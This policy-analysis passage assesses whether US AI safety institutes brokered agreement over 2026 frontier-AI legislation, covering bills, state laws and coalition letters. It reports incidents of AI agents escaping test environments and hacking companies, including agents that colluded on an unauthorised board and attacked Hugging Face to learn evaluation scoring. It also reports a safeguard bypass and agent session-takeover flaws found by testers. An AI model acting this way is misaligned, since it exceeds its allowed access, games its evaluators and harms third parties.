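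The SAFE AI Act would give the US institute, CAISI, the most power. Hashim and colleagues explain that CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close a gap in President Trump's June order. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

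An institute with these powers would be a regulator, more like the European AI Office than the body that ITI and ARI supported in 2024. It might arrange compromises more easily, because developers would have to deal with it, but it would also have to rule against people whose trust it would need as a broker.

The sponsors mostly say that events prompted their proposals. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer mentioned recent incidents and expert warnings. Neither cited an institute's finding, and the announcement named no company or campaign group as a supporter.

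Trahan's reason is more closely related to the institutes' work. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities led her to support a federal bill, after Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. The UK institute published its own independent test results soon after Anthropic's announcement, which probably made the company's claims harder to dismiss as marketing. It is plausible that the UK results influenced Trahan, but she herself credited the announcement.

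The biggest shift during 2026 was in how the proposals treated state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June version of Obernolte and Trahan's plan. One safety group said that version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill also overrode some state laws, as did a September Senate draft, even though the draft would have let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws.

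Campaigners had asked for this change and OpenAI had argued against it. The institutes had no visible part in it. Democrats, who wrote or co-wrote all three proposals, won control of Congress in the November elections, which is enough to explain the change.

### Repairs and delays

The clearest effects of the institutes' findings are on products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that American testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other tricks to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the institutes' testers had found a way around the safeguards on its Claude models that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The company redesigned part of the safeguards to deal with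 the underlying weakness, because blocking that one method would have left similar ones open.

These repairs protected users. They pass the third test for developers because the companies acted on the results, but they fail the fourth because both companies already wanted to find such flaws and neither changed its view of what governments should require.

No developer is publicly known to have postponed a model because an institute reported a danger. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in summer 2026 but began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites Sam Altman's complaint about this "bad news" and an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch in July. Officials evidently could hold back a release without a law. The US institute has published no finding that explains why they did, and by then the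 president's June order had put other agencies in charge of the classified cyber tests.

Anthropic published an argument for third-party testing in March 2024. A month later, Anthropic's Jack Clark expressed doubts about pre-deployment testing, but these concerned practice, so his later praise for third-party testing does not show that he changed his mind about the principle. The institutes may well have eased his doubts by showing that the tests could work. That would be a modest success on a point of detail, where Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect one.

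### What others settled without an institute

While Congress debated, three states passed laws on frontier AI. California required developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, New York adopted a similar approach, and Illinois added independent audits. OpenAI came to treat these laws as a possible national standard. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they handle dangerous capabilities.

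Legislators, governors and lobbyists worked out these compromises in public and under a deadline. The institutes influenced them at most distantly, through California's expert report, which drew on the International AI Safety Report.

A non-profit, the independent evaluator METR, also did the best-known investigation of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

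This was close to the neutral fact-finding that governments had promised in 2023. By then, the US institute had stopped publishing reviews of American models, so even a thorough investigation by its own staff might have stayed secret. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. METR needed no government mandate, but it could not compel a company to cooperate either, so access would still be voluntary if a non-profit replaced an institute.

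The summer's incidents then brought two coalitions together. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause. The signatories told senators that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further.

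Consumer and democracy groups had joined a public warning about extinction, a larger step than anything in the 2024 letter. They cited the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as their reasons and did not mention either institute. No developer signed, and again no union or civil-rights organisation did.

ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR AI and Public Knowledge signed both this letter and the October 2024 one. In 2024 they joined developers in asking for a body that could test models, but in 2026 they asked for binding rules on companies, without the developers. Most of them probably wanted such rules all along, so the first letter may have left that demand out.

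A separate letter to Senate leaders, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, objected to an institute-centred compromise. It called a proposal to let CAISI make rules for audits "legitimate", but argued that the Senate draft containing it would not require "a single company to actually make its product safe". It rejected the loss of state laws in exchange.

### The case that the institutes brokered something

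Defenders of the institutes can point out that the coalitions were far apart in 2023, when one side was calling for a government-enforced pause and some on the other regarded the whole subject as an attack on progress. Within 18 months, OpenAI, Meta and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were asking Congress for the same thing. Stix and Maas's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement fits this well. Developers wanted expert testing and a national alternative to state rules, safety groups wanted scrutiny, and an institute gave each some of what it wanted.

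The agreement also survived the failed bills, a hostile new administration and the first change of name. In June 2025 ARI's president credited the institute's survival to this broad support, MacKenzie reported. A year later, OpenAI wanted a law under which the centre would evaluate the most capable models. By then, legislators of both parties had drafted bills around the centre, and developers had fixed serious flaws that its staff found. Without an institute, anyone proposing compulsory evaluation would first have had to explain who could carry it out.

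This defence also sets a reasonable standard for a small, young organisation, which should not be expected to reconcile people who disagree about whether AI could end humanity. An institute reduces the conflict a little if it gives them a shared method of testing and a body they can all support.

### The case that they served two coalitions and left out the third

The critic can accept nearly all of this and still point out that at most two of the 66 signatories in October 2024 came from the present-harm coalition. The campaigners asked for tests of models, but never for tests of how employers or benefits offices use them. OpenAI's plan concerned weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Developers and safety researchers already agreed that such risks deserved study, so an institute could study them without bringing in anyone who did not already largely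 agree.

The critic can also point out that the one clear rapprochement involving consumer groups, the September 2026 letter, happened outside the institutes and against the developers' wishes. Senator Cantwell had tried to authorise the institute in 2024. By October 2026 she was trying to do a broker's work herself, proposing a framework for both catastrophic risks and "other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

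Unions and civil-rights groups may have stayed away from the campaign because they wanted enforceable rights and saw little use in a testing laboratory. If so, nobody shut them out. Ministers and political appointees, not the institutes' staff, made the decisions to drop bias and fairness.

In the first reply, the defender explains the missing signatures but also concedes that the institutes had nothing these groups wanted. The second reply correctly places responsibility on the governments, but it does not help a tenant or job applicant whose complaint was outside the remit, and it does little to rebut the critic's description of whom the institutes served. The defender has the better argument about developers and safety groups. Their views on testing before release did move closer, and the institutes were one of several causes.
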